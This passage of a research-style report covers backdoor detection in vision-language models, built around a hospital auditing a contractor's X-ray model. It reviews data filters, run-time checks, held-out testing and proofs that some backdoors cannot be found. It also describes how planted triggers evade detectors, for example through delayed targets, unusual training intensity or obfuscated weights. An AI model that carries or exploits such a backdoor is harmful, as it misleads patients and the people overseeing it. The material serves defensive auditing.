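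The conditions were also much easier than those an auditor would face. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the tuning data, compared with 1% to 5% in most of the VLM attacks described earlier. The triggers were natural requests, such as asking to see login details, which could plausibly come up in a conversation. A random string would be much less likely to appear by accident. The malicious outputs were conspicuous labels, whereas a false "healthy chest" would look like any other answer unless someone compared it with the X-ray.

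The loop is much less useful when the input includes an image, because the model produces text and can't generate its own next image. The auditor could keep one X-ray and let only the questions change, which might set off a text trigger but would never produce the grey square.

Another query method, ICLScan, tests how easily the model picks up a new backdoor. The auditor puts several worked examples in the prompt, a few of which contain an invented trigger and a bad answer. A model that already has a backdoor tends to copy the bad examples, while a clean model follows the majority. Hasan and Hossain report almost perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries, but the auditor has to know what type of target the attacker chose. The published results are again for language models. An auditor could put the invented trigger in an image instead, but this would work only if the VLM can learn from several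 example images in one prompt.

### What counts as a clean reference?

Several of these methods depend on a reference model, sometimes less explicitly than AMDET depends on its anchor model. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) needs a clean baseline, although it calls its detector "knowledge-free" and criticises other methods for relying on clean models. The detector uses the same idea as ICLScan, that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor more easily. It flags a model whose error on a set of invented triggers is lower than the clean baseline's by some threshold.

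Hiring a second contractor doesn't guarantee a clean reference, because both contractors may start from the same backdoored base model.

A clean reference can also mislead the auditor. A public base model has never been tuned on X-rays, so almost all the differences between it and the hospital's model will come from the radiology training that the hospital paid for. The false-alarm rates reported for these methods mostly don't address this problem. Hasan and Hossain's clean models were base models with no fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls that were closer to what an auditor needs, but none was a model without a backdoor tuned on the subject that the backdoor introduces, such as whales. They expect their methods would rank the same words high for such a model.

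Their control design suggests a better reference than copies of the base model tuned on similar X-rays. If the contractor hands over its X-rays, the hospital's own radiologists could write new reports for a large sample, and someone the hospital trusts could tune the base model on those images and reports. This model would be trained on the same images as the contractor's, including any grey squares, but with honest reports. A difference between the two models would then be much more likely to come from the reports the contractor used. It could still reflect a harmless difference in how the two groups of radiologists write, so the auditor would have to check whether the suspicious words change a diagnosis or only its phrasing.

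## Can triggers be caught in the training data or at run time instead?

A backdoor is useless to an attacker until someone sends the hospital an input containing the trigger. The trigger is usually also in some of the contractor's training examples. Sample-level detection checks training examples or inputs for the trigger, one at a time.

If the contractor hands over its X-rays and reports, the hospital can discard the suspicious ones and tune the public base model itself on the rest. The new model may be safe even if the contractor cheated. If the contractor removed the poisoned examples before handing over the data, a filter would find nothing, but the new model couldn't learn the backdoor from that data either. The delivered model would still contain the backdoor, so a clean result on the data doesn't show that the delivered model is safe, or that the base model is.

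Run-time checks have a similar limit. A year without alarms shows only that nobody sent a trigger the check could recognise.

### Filtering by where the model looks

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, introduced BYE, the filter that looks for attention concentrated in one spot. The hospital would first tune a model on the suspect data, so that the model learns any backdoor the data contains. BYE then runs this model on the same examples and records how the first token of each answer spreads its attention over the image. If a_t is the share of attention on patch t, the entropy is

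H = −Σ a_t log a_t.

LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches. Attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of 6.4, while attention spread evenly over four patches has an entropy of 1.4. A trigger patch tends to pull the entropy down, but only in some layers of the model. To find those layers, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies in each layer and keeps the layers where

|μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ≥ 2,

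where μ and σ are the curves' means and standard deviations. It averages each example's entropy over these layers, splits the examples into two groups, and discards the group with the lower entropy.

The tests used LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 on four datasets: school science questions, abstract diagrams, everyday photographs and satellite images. In each, 10% of the training examples had a small black square in the centre of the image and the same reply. BYE found 80% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples, and its precision implies it discarded fewer than 1% of the clean ones.

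BYE did best on the satellite images, which is encouraging for a hospital with unusual pictures. It works out what is normal for each dataset, so unfamiliar kinds of image may affect it less than they would a detector with a fixed standard. Unfamiliar triggers are a bigger problem. When the trigger was several patches scattered over the image, about a fifth of the examples BYE discarded were clean. BYE also ignores attention to the text, so it can't directly detect a text trigger.

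### Filtering by how attention is divided

TCAP, from January 2026, measures how the model divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's question. The system instructions here include both the fixed text that sets the model's role and the formatting marks around each message. Liu and colleagues found that a trigger disturbs this division in a few attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer. Some heads shift attention from the system instructions to the part of the input containing the trigger, and others do the reverse.

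The system instructions are the same in every example, so TCAP uses their share of attention as its baseline. It searches the last eight layers for attention heads in which this share separates a minority of examples from the rest. The ten best heads then vote on each example, and TCAP gives more weight to those it estimates are more reliable.

Liu and colleagues tested five image triggers on the science questions, with InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. TCAP found 70% to 100% of the poisoned examples and, judging by its precision, discarded at most about 1.5% of the clean ones. On the same data, BYE's results varied by model. With InternVL2.5, it found 96% of the examples with a patch but none of the Blended examples, as expected for a trigger spread over the whole image. With LLaVA-NeXT, it found only 7% of the patch examples. With Qwen3-VL, it found nearly all of them but also discarded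 about 65% of the clean examples.

A backdoor can survive when filtering misses a few poisoned examples. In a test of the Blended attack on Qwen3-VL, TCAP found 93% of the poisoned science questions, leaving about 44 in the data. The model tuned on the filtered data still gave the target output on 15.6% of triggered inputs.

TCAP's performance can also depend heavily on its settings. Its F1 score on SIG, a faint wave pattern across the image, was 89.7% with ten voting heads but would have been 1.4% with six. Liu and colleagues could compare settings because they had poisoned the examples themselves, but an auditor doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

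TCAP can also detect text triggers. On all three models, it found every example that began with "Hello!", with no false alarms. It detected a subtler trigger, which rewrites questions to have a particular grammatical structure, with F1 scores between 88% and 99.9%. If the filter removes a text trigger from the data, it also prevents images from activating the same backdoor.

None of these tests used a poisoning rate below 5%, although text attacks in *BackdoorVLM* worked at about 1%. Every test of BYE and TCAP also included poisoned data, so the tests don't show what either filter would discard from a clean dataset. Both filters look for a group of examples that differs from the rest, which in a collection of X-rays might be those of children, or of patients too ill to leave their beds for a normal scan.

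### Following the answer for longer

BYE and TCAP both examine only the first token of the answer. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cues*, propose EVO-Detect, which follows the first five. At each step, it records how attention moves between the image and the text. It also runs the model with the question removed and with the image removed. Let p_full, p_img and p_txt be the model's probabilities for the next token given the full input, the image alone and the text alone. The contribution gap is

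g = JS(p_full, p_img) − JS(p_full, p_txt),

where JS measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If an image trigger controls the answer, the image alone gives almost the same probabilities as the full input, and g should be negative. A text trigger should make it positive.

A legitimate X-ray report also depends mostly on the image, so a negative gap alone doesn't show that an example contains a trigger. EVO-Detect compares each example with 64 trusted ones, which the hospital could take from its own records. It also needs a set of unusual but harmless controls, such as noisy images. It flags any example that scores higher than 90% of these controls, so it will flag about one in ten of the controls themselves.

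The table gives the average attack success rate after filtering and retraining, over four datasets and two models.

| Filter | Image triggers | Text triggers | Two-part triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| BYE | 69.7% | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| TCAP | 36.0% | 43.4% | 71.8% |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |

The result on two-part triggers is the most valuable, because these backdoors stayed inactive unless both parts were present. But the figures for the older filters need care, because they differ between papers. For the Blended attack on Qwen3-VL and the science questions, Liu and colleagues report that TCAP reduced the attack's success rate to 15.6% and left the model 96.7% accurate. Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 56.7% and an accuracy of 60.0% for the same combination. Many of the accuracy figures in Huang and colleagues' comparison are whole tenths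 or ninths, such as 40.0% and 88.9%, which suggests small test sets. Each earlier filter in this series did badly in the tests published with its successor, and EVO-Detect is too new to have been tested this way.

EVO-Detect's five-token window is short for a radiology report. When attackers delayed the target by seven tokens, a two-part backdoor still worked 43.3% of the time after filtering. Extending the window to twelve tokens reduced this to 3.3%. Catching a model that writes forty accurate words before leaving out the fluid would require a much longer window, which the experiments didn't include. EVO-Detect takes about four seconds per example, roughly twice as long as BYE or TCAP, so checking 20,000 X-rays would take about 22 hours, which is practical if the hospital runs the check only once.

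### Covering the image piece by piece

If the hospital has no training data, it can check each X-ray as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that divides the image into 256 squares, covers them one at a time in random order, and records the vision encoder's vector after each step. It stops when three-quarters of the image is covered.

As more of a clean image is covered, its vector changes steadily. A triggered image's vector depends mostly on the trigger, so it hardly changes until the covering disables the trigger, and then it changes sharply. The detector measures the average distance between the first five vectors, multiplies it by a fixed factor, and uses the result as the radius for grouping all the vectors. If they form more than one group, it flags the image.

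On LLaVA-1.5, the detector caught 97 of 100 triggered photographs but flagged 23.8% of the clean ones. Across five attacks, it caught 83% to 97% of triggered images and flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones. If the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day and one of them carries a trigger, staff would have to check about 238 false alarms to find it at LLaVA's rates. Using larger squares reduced false alarms on a CLIP-type model from 25.8% to 6.7%, but detection fell from 95.8% to 86.4%.

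The check took 3.2 seconds per image on LLaVA, which took 9.9 seconds to write a caption. Detection failed on the CLIP-type model when images were strongly compressed, so the hospital would have to run the check before its software compresses the images.

The test images came from different collections than those used to plant the backdoors. For example, an encoder backdoored on small pictures of animals and vehicles was tested on traffic signs. This was a better test of domain shift than the tests of the filters, though it included no medical images.

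The bigger limitation is that the detector examines only the vision encoder. *BackdoorVLM* showed that an attacker can plant an image trigger by tuning only the language model. This leaves the encoder clean, so the trigger should not make its vector jump. The detector also cannot catch text triggers, which do not pass through the encoder. It might catch the image half of a two-part trigger if the encoder had learned to react to that half alone, but Huang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

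### Scrambling the question

A second run-time check, Trap on Text, uses the whole model. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) bases the check on the observation that an image trigger makes the model ignore the question. The check runs the model twice on the same image, once with the real question and once with every token of the question replaced by a random one. It flags the image if the two answers share a phrase and the model is about equally confident in both. It doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs the output probabilities to measure confidence.

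On LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, the check reduced the success rates of the patch and Blended attacks from over 90% to at most 0.3%. With only 1% of the training data poisoned, the rates on LLaVA after the check were 4.8% for the patch and 1.7% for Blended. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed, which suggests almost no false alarms, although Rong and colleagues don't report a separate figure for them.

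The hospital shouldn't expect the same results. Both test collections consist of multiple-choice questions, which models usually answer with a single letter. Two normal answers would therefore rarely share a phrase, whereas radiology reports share many. The hospital also sends the same question with every X-ray, and a model tuned that way may have learned to write a report whatever the question is. Scrambling the question would then change the report little, and the check could keep flagging X-rays without a trigger. Asking a different sensible question, such as which way the patient is facing, might work better, though nobody seems to have tested this. A triggered model might still answer "healthy chest", while a clean one should not.

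Trap on Text should also miss text triggers, because scrambling the question removes the trigger and the answer changes as it would in a clean model. The same applies to a two-part trigger that doesn't work without its word. However, when Rong and colleagues tested a patch combined with the word "banana", the defence reduced the success rate from 32% to 4.5%. This result is weak evidence about the backdoors in *BackdoorVLM* that worked more than 90% of the time, because the "banana" backdoor was much less reliable even without a defence.

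### Objects and meanings as triggers

None of the five papers tested a semantic trigger, such as a pacemaker or a contradiction between the question and the image. Trap on Text might detect the pacemaker if its presence forced the same answer to every question. It would probably miss the contradiction, which disappears when the question is removed. BYE might show attention concentrated on the pacemaker, but a clean model could have good reason to attend to it too. TCAP and EVO-Detect are more promising because they don't depend on the trigger's shape, but how well they would detect semantic triggers is unknown without a proper held-out test.

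### What to do with an alarm

Run-time checks are most useful when a missed backdoor could do serious harm and someone is available to review the alarms. The hospital could send each flagged X-ray to a radiologist instead of rejecting it. The patient would then get a correct reading if the alarm was real, and a false alarm would take a few minutes of the radiologist's time. At a false-alarm rate of 24%, however, the hospital would lose much of the benefit of buying the model.

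False alarms may also be more common on some X-rays than others. A detector is more likely to flag an X-ray with a rare implant or poor exposure, and the patient may need a prompt reading. Before adopting the check, the hospital could run it on its 2,000 test X-rays to estimate how many false alarms to expect and on which kinds of image.

A real alarm also gives the auditor an input containing the actual trigger, which a search of the weights may have failed to find. The auditor can copy any suspicious mark from the flagged X-ray onto others that show disease. If the model classifies those as healthy too, but not when they carry a different mark of the same size, the hospital has strong evidence of a backdoor and can stop using the model.

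## How should a detector be tested before its verdict is believed?

Before the hospital acts on a detector's verdict, it needs to know how often the detector is wrong about models like the one it bought. Published accuracy figures rarely show this, because the people who design a detector usually also plant the backdoors they test it on, and they may unintentionally tune it to those backdoors. A held-out evaluation instead uses triggers, tasks, domains and models that were not used to design the detector.

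### Testing on hidden models

The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half with backdoors, and used them in a series of rounds. Each round had its own task, such as classifying images or answering questions about a text. Research teams developed their detectors on some of a round's models, and NIST kept the others hidden.

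Each team packaged its detector as a program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the hidden models using a machine without network access and returned the scores. If the teams had received the models, they could have inspected them by hand or worked out what the triggers looked like, and the scores would have measured the researchers' skill as well as the detector's performance.

Most rounds had two hidden sets, a test set and a holdout set. Teams could submit detectors repeatedly against the test set and might have learned something about it from their scores, so the holdout set was used to check for this. In the image classification round of February 2021, scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so this apparently hadn't happened. But several detectors did much better on the models the teams had been given than on either hidden set. One team's second, third and fourth submissions were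 very good on the models it had been given and poor on the hidden ones.

NIST also ran detectors from three image classification rounds on the models from the other rounds. The task was the same each time, but good results in one round often didn't carry over to another. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models and poorly on those from the rounds before and after. A second team's detectors did well on the February 2021 models but not on the earlier ones. A third team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, probably because the team had seen more kinds.

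These comparisons stayed within one task. Comparing across tasks, Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their methods. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Detectors that look for statistical oddities in the weights were faster, but worked best on small models and when the team had a reference set of similar models. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, and none of the rounds used a VLM.

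### Withholding whole kinds of case

For a held-out evaluation, testers have to keep whole kinds of case, such as a type of trigger, away from the detector's designers. Splitting a pool of models at random doesn't do this, because if every backdoor in the pool uses a square patch, every backdoor in the test set does too.

| What testers withhold | Example | Error this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A family of triggers | Design on patches, test on faint patterns over the whole image | The detector recognises a shape rather than a backdoor |
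| A type of target | Design on fixed sentences, test on omitted findings | The detector notices only repeated wording |
| A modality | Design on text triggers, test on image and two-part triggers | The detector never searches the other input |
| A base model | Design on LLaVA, test on Qwen | The detector relies on a peculiarity of one model |
| A fine-tuning method | Design on LoRA adapters, test on a tuned projector | The detector reads only the weights that LoRA changed |
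| An image domain | Design on photographs, test on X-rays | The detector misses triggers in specialised images, or finds the images themselves suspicious |

A detector's performance can depend heavily on the base model. BYE, a filter that looks for concentrated attention, caught a patch trigger reliably with one VLM and mostly missed it with another. The fine-tuning method can also affect how hard a backdoor is to detect. In its early rounds, NIST trained image classifiers from scratch, each from a different random start. Later it planted backdoors in models that were already trained, and their weights changed very little. Reese and colleagues say this made detection easier in some ways, particularly for methods that examine the weights.

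Some of these tests can't be run. NIST couldn't try its image detectors on language models, because each detector accepted only one kind of model. A test report should list such cases as not covered. If it leaves them out, an average over the remaining cases makes the detector look more general than it is.

The hospital's model may also differ from the design models in several ways at once, and no one can test every combination. For the February 2021 image round, the settings NIST controlled allowed about 900 million different models, and NIST had about 300 to analyse. Testers therefore have to sample combinations, and they should report results separately for each withheld kind. The hospital needs the result for the kind closest to its own model, or the worst result if none is close.

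### Backdoors planted in an unusual way

Even a test with varied triggers can be too narrow if every backdoor comes from the same training recipe. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem with three detectors for text classifiers. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, while the third detector is a classifier trained to separate clean from backdoored models using statistics of their weights. On 140 models from one TrojAI round, the three detectors found 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly passed 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

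Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors and varied how intensively they trained the models on the poisoned examples. Stronger or weaker training than usual made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On one dataset, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The classifier had learned to recognize backdoored models trained in the usual way, but an attacker has no reason to train them that way.

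PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoored models from the TrojAI round, and Reese and colleagues cite it as one of the programme's successes. But even with ordinary training, it found almost none of the backdoors in models tuned on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The average over a large benchmark can easily hide a failure like this.

This evidence comes from one fairly small language model, and the experiments on training intensity measured only missed backdoors, not false alarms. TrojAI's later analysis still supports the main point, since many of its detectors were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. They were less sensitive to the source of the data, which doesn't fit PICCOLO's failure on SST-2, so testers should vary both the training settings and the data source.

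Benchmark builders tend to discard backdoors that work only some of the time, which leaves another gap in testing. TrojAI's first round on large language models included a backdoored model only if every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. An attacker who can try repeatedly may be content with a much lower rate. Reese and colleagues report how the detectors performed on weaker backdoors that NIST had left out of the official sets.

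In a question-answering round, the weaker backdoors made little difference, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05. In the language model round, four teams' detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set, but the worst of the four did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Some fall was likely on any new set, because the official set also had only 12 models and the testers had picked each team's best submission on it. The size of the worst fall still suggests that a perfect score on strong backdoors is weak evidence of how well a detector finds weaker ones.

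### Clean models from honest suppliers

A detector could find every backdoor by flagging every model, so the clean models in a test matter as much as the backdoored ones. False alarms were a problem throughout the TrojAI program. A clean classifier can look backdoored if it is badly trained and keeps confusing two classes, or if adversarial examples easily fool it. NIST therefore made its models as accurate as it could and trained them to resist adversarial examples.

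This was sensible for research on backdoors, but it also made the clean models better than some that a hospital might buy, since honest suppliers sometimes deliver mediocre models. CLIP-Inspector, which searches for a trigger class by class, raised its only false alarm on a mediocre model, the aircraft classifier.

The clean models in the test should include fine-tunes from many domains, such as radiology, satellite images and scanned forms. Some should come from small or repetitive datasets, and some should be slightly overtrained. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the detector reacts to backdoors or merely to specialised training. The published test of AMDET, which searches a text encoder for a trigger-like vector, had this weakness because its clean models all came from one collection of captions.

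Testers should also train a matching clean model for each backdoored one, using the same base model, data and settings but leaving out the poisoned examples. If the backdoored models were all trained for longer than the clean ones, for example, a detector could score well by recognising the longer training rather than the backdoor.

A model with an accidental shortcut, such as one learned from the clinic whose machine prints a grey square, is harder to classify. Testers could count such models separately, and should decide how to count them before seeing which ones the detector flags.

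### Fixing the threshold

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. If the designers choose the threshold after seeing the test results, they can pick a value that happens to separate the backdoored models from the clean ones in that test. The same applies to other settings, such as the number of voting heads in the training-data filter TCAP.

Jindal and colleagues describe CLIP-Inspector's threshold of 2 as fixed in advance, but they also defend it with results from their 50 test models. For practical use, they suggest setting the threshold with a small group of clean and backdoored models, then keeping it for scans with the same number of classes and search images. An auditor who does this needs a separate group of models to test the detector. Submitting the detector as a finished program, as the TrojAI teams did, prevents anyone from adjusting the threshold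 after the hidden models arrive.

The usual measure of a detector, the AUROC, depends only on how the detector's scores rank the models, not on any threshold. TrojAI's early rounds used a stricter measure, cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over the models, where p is the probability the detector gives to the correct verdict on a model. Answering 50% every time gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. To beat a round, a team had to get below 0.345, which is equivalent to always giving the correct verdict a probability above 71%.

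The programme later switched to AUROC to avoid penalising detectors whose scores ranked the models well but were poor probability estimates. That is reasonable in a competition with hundreds of models. The hospital has one model and nothing to rank it against, so it needs to know the detector's rates of misses and false alarms at a threshold fixed beforehand.

### Who should build the test models?

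An independent team with no method of its own should build the backdoored test cases, because it has less reason to make the test easy or hard. Even honest designers tend to plant the kinds of backdoor they had in mind when they built the detector. Researchers with a rival method have an incentive to make the test hard, and each training-data filter described earlier did badly in tests run by the team that developed its successor.

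Some of the test models should come from people who know how the detector works and are trying to defeat it, since a dishonest supplier can read the same papers as an auditor. CLIP-Inspector and AMDET report such tests by their own designers, but a separate team would have more reason to keep trying to defeat the detector. That team can publish how often the detector failed without revealing the methods that defeated it.

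A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that tests VLM backdoor detectors this way across domains. CLIP-Inspector's test covered ten image collections, but its designers ran the test themselves and tuned most of the models from the same base. *BackdoorVLM* could supply some of the backdoored generative models for a proper test, but it was designed to compare attacks, so the testers would also have to collect many honest fine-tunes. Until somebody runs such a test, the hospital has to rely on the designers' own figures, and the size of their tests limits how much it can conclude from them.

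### What one false alarm in ten can show

CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. The obvious estimate of its false-alarm rate is 10%, but many other rates could have produced the same result. An exact 95% confidence interval runs between two limits. At the upper limit p, the chance of seeing at most one false alarm in ten would be only 2.5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 45%.

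At the lower limit, the chance of seeing at least one would be only 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.3%.

Ten clean models are too few for the hospital to tell whether the detector's true false-alarm rate is 0.3% or 45%. At 0.3%, an alarm on the hospital's model would be very worrying, but at 45%, almost half of all clean models would set one off.

The estimate for missed backdoors is more precise because it comes from 40 backdoored models. CLIP-Inspector missed two of them, or 5%, and the same calculation gives an interval from about 0.6% to 17%. In the tests, the list of candidate classes always included the true target, so this rate applies only when the auditor's list does too.

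Both intervals also assume that the models are independent draws from one large population. But the models came in groups of five, each group tuned on one image collection, and models from the same group may fail together. The three errors came from models tuned on three different specialised collections.

On those three collections alone, the detector wrongly flagged one of three clean models and missed two of 12 backdoored ones. The intervals become 0.8% to 91% for false alarms and 2% to 48% for misses. Choosing these collections after seeing where the errors fell may overstate the detector's error rates. But chest X-rays are specialised too, so these wide intervals may be closer to what the hospital knows about how the detector would perform on its own model.

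Narrower intervals require many more models. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 1%, testers need to run the detector on about 300 clean models with no false alarms. NIST's simpler models, such as its image classifiers, took 5 to 10 hours each to train on a data-centre processor. At that rate, training 300 clean models would take 1,500 to 3,000 processor-hours, and testers would need backdoored models as well. Adapters for a VLM may take more or less time to train, but testers would also need unpoisoned data from many fields.

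### How much a verdict changes the odds

To estimate how likely its model is to have a backdoor, the hospital would need to know how common backdoors are among similar models (the base rate), even if it knew the detector's exact error rates.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested AMDET on CLIP's text encoder. For backdoors that link a trigger in the text to a target text, they report a recall of 91.67% and a precision of 87.30%. In this test, 300 models had such backdoors, so AMDET found 275 and missed 25. The precision implies about 315 alarms, 40 of them false. If the clean models were split evenly among the experiment's six settings, this setting also had 300 clean models, and the false-alarm rate was 13.3%.

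Suppose one in 1,000 supplied models has a backdoor, and auditors scan 120,000 models. Of the 120 with backdoors, AMDET would flag 110 and pass 10. Of the 119,880 clean models, it would flag 15,984 and pass 103,896. Only 110 of the 16,094 flagged models, or about 0.7%, would have a backdoor. Among the models that passed, about one in 10,400 would have one.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
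|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.01% (1 in 10,400) |
| 1 in 100 | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 43% | 1.1% |

The published precision of 87.3% is no guide to any of these alarms, because it comes from a test in which about half the models had backdoors. A simpler way to carry the result to a different base rate is to use odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate).

An AMDET alarm multiplies the hospital's odds that the model has a backdoor by 0.917/0.133, or about 6.9, and a pass divides them by 0.867/0.083, or about 10.4. These factors are the same whatever the starting odds.

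Nobody has a good estimate of the base rate of backdoors in purchased VLMs. A hospital that buys from an established supplier and has no reason for suspicion might put it at one in 1,000 or lower. At that rate, an alarm justifies further investigation, but not rejecting the model or accusing the supplier. If there are already doubts about the supplier, the base rate is higher, and a model that passes still has about a 1% risk of containing a backdoor. A hospital may not want to accept that risk for a model that reads X-rays.

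A second detector would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. If two detectors erred independently, the hospital could multiply their effects on the odds. But the same specialised training might mislead both. TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the benefit of combining detectors was less consistent on the holdout models than on the test models.

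### Why a new domain makes these figures less certain

The odds calculation applies AMDET's error rates to the hospital's model, although none of the clean encoders in AMDET's test was tuned on radiology reports. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which models the testers sampled, but not for the hospital's model being a different kind of model.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain even on CLIP. A second experiment with the same thresholds gave a recall of 97.33% and a precision of 75.65%. If it also used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the false-alarm rate was 31%, and an alarm multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by only about 3. But precision also depends on the mix of models, so the false-alarm rates in the two experiments may differ by less than this suggests.

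The miss rate is also uncertain because it applies to backdoors with a fixed text trigger that works on nearly any sentence, and the contractor may have planted something else. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor, and a 50% chance that any backdoor is the kind AMDET can find. If AMDET treats models with other kinds of backdoor like clean models, it passes 86.7% of them. The overall miss rate is then 47.5% instead of 8.3%, and a pass lowers the hospital's risk from 10% to 5.7% instead of 1.1%.

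The hospital could reduce some of this uncertainty with a small test. Someone it trusts could tune 40 models on X-rays, 20 of them honest and 20 with backdoors that the auditor knows nothing about, and the auditor would scan them all with the threshold already fixed. Even if the detector made no mistakes, the 95% interval for each error rate would reach up to about 17%. The true uncertainty would be greater, because models tuned on the same hospital's X-rays have a lot in common. But if the detector flagged half of the honest models, the hospital would know that its alarms are of little use there.

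## Can any audit prove that a model has no backdoor?

Even a detector with well-measured error rates gives the hospital only a probability that the model has a backdoor. The hospital may want proof that there is none before it relies on the model for diagnoses.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the model makes a dangerous error on a fraction p of ordinary X-rays. If the hospital picks n of them at random, the chance of seeing no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The boundary is at

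(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This gives the bound of 0.15% for the hospital's 2,000 X-rays, which applies only to ordinary X-rays. If one ordinary X-ray in a million contained the grey square by chance, the backdoor would add at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate. The hospital's 2,000 X-rays would have a 0.2% chance of including such an image, and the hospital would need about 3 million X-rays for a 95% chance.

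The auditor could instead invent triggers and try them, but there are too many to try them all. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, which allows 49,408³, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴, strings of three tokens. A million tries would cover about one in 120 million of them, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 3,800 years. There are even more possible image triggers, since a greyscale patch of only 4 × 4 pixels has 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, versions.

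An auditor can prove that a model has no backdoor by testing every possible input, but this is practical only when there are few of them. If a model took only ten yes-or-no answers, an auditor could check all 1,024 combinations. Images and text have far too many possible inputs, so the auditor has to use a search that doesn't test them all, such as trigger inversion. A failed search would prove that there is no backdoor only if the search were certain to find any backdoor that existed. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no practical search can guarantee this.

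### Backdoors that no practical audit can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whichever decision it wants by making a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

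They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition therefore covers detectors that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can test. But the theorems describe what happens as the problem grows, so they don't establish how much computation it would take to detect a backdoor in a model of a particular size.

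Their first theorem is about an auditor who can only query the model. It applies to any classifier and assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This remains true if the auditor can read the weights, so trigger inversion would fail too. But an auditor with the weights might notice that the model contains something extra, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights hide the backdoor's presence.

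These triggers are also *non-replicable*, meaning someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. If a run-time check caught one triggered X-ray, the hospital couldn't copy a mark from it onto other X-rays to confirm the backdoor.

The second theorem shows that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of features that the trainer draws at random instead of learning. The company can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. These triggers are easier to copy, because anyone who has seen one triggered input can activate the backdoor on any other input.

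Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that every neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change at all. A buyer therefore can't count on further tuning to destroy a hidden backdoor. But an auditor would surely be suspicious of a model that didn't respond to tuning.

### Extending the theorems to larger models

The one-layer networks are far simpler than a VLM, and later work has tried to cover more complex models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) considers suppliers who scramble a finished model to protect their trade secrets. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that preserves what a program does but hides how it works. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell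 their scrambled versions apart.

If honest suppliers scramble their models in this way, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that an auditor can't detect even with the weights. For neural networks, the triggers are also non-replicable. The version for language models requires a way to hide a secret message in ordinary text, and it leaves open whether the triggers are non-replicable.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. A hospital that receives a standard model with ordinary weights is not in the situation they describe.

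*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims that a supplier can plant a provably undetectable backdoor in pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, which many VLMs use as image encoders. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added to its weights. An auditor who had the original weights could therefore see that somebody had altered them, but not whether the alteration was harmless. An honest supplier would have little reason to add such noise, so its presence might be worth questioning. The backdoored models also lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy.

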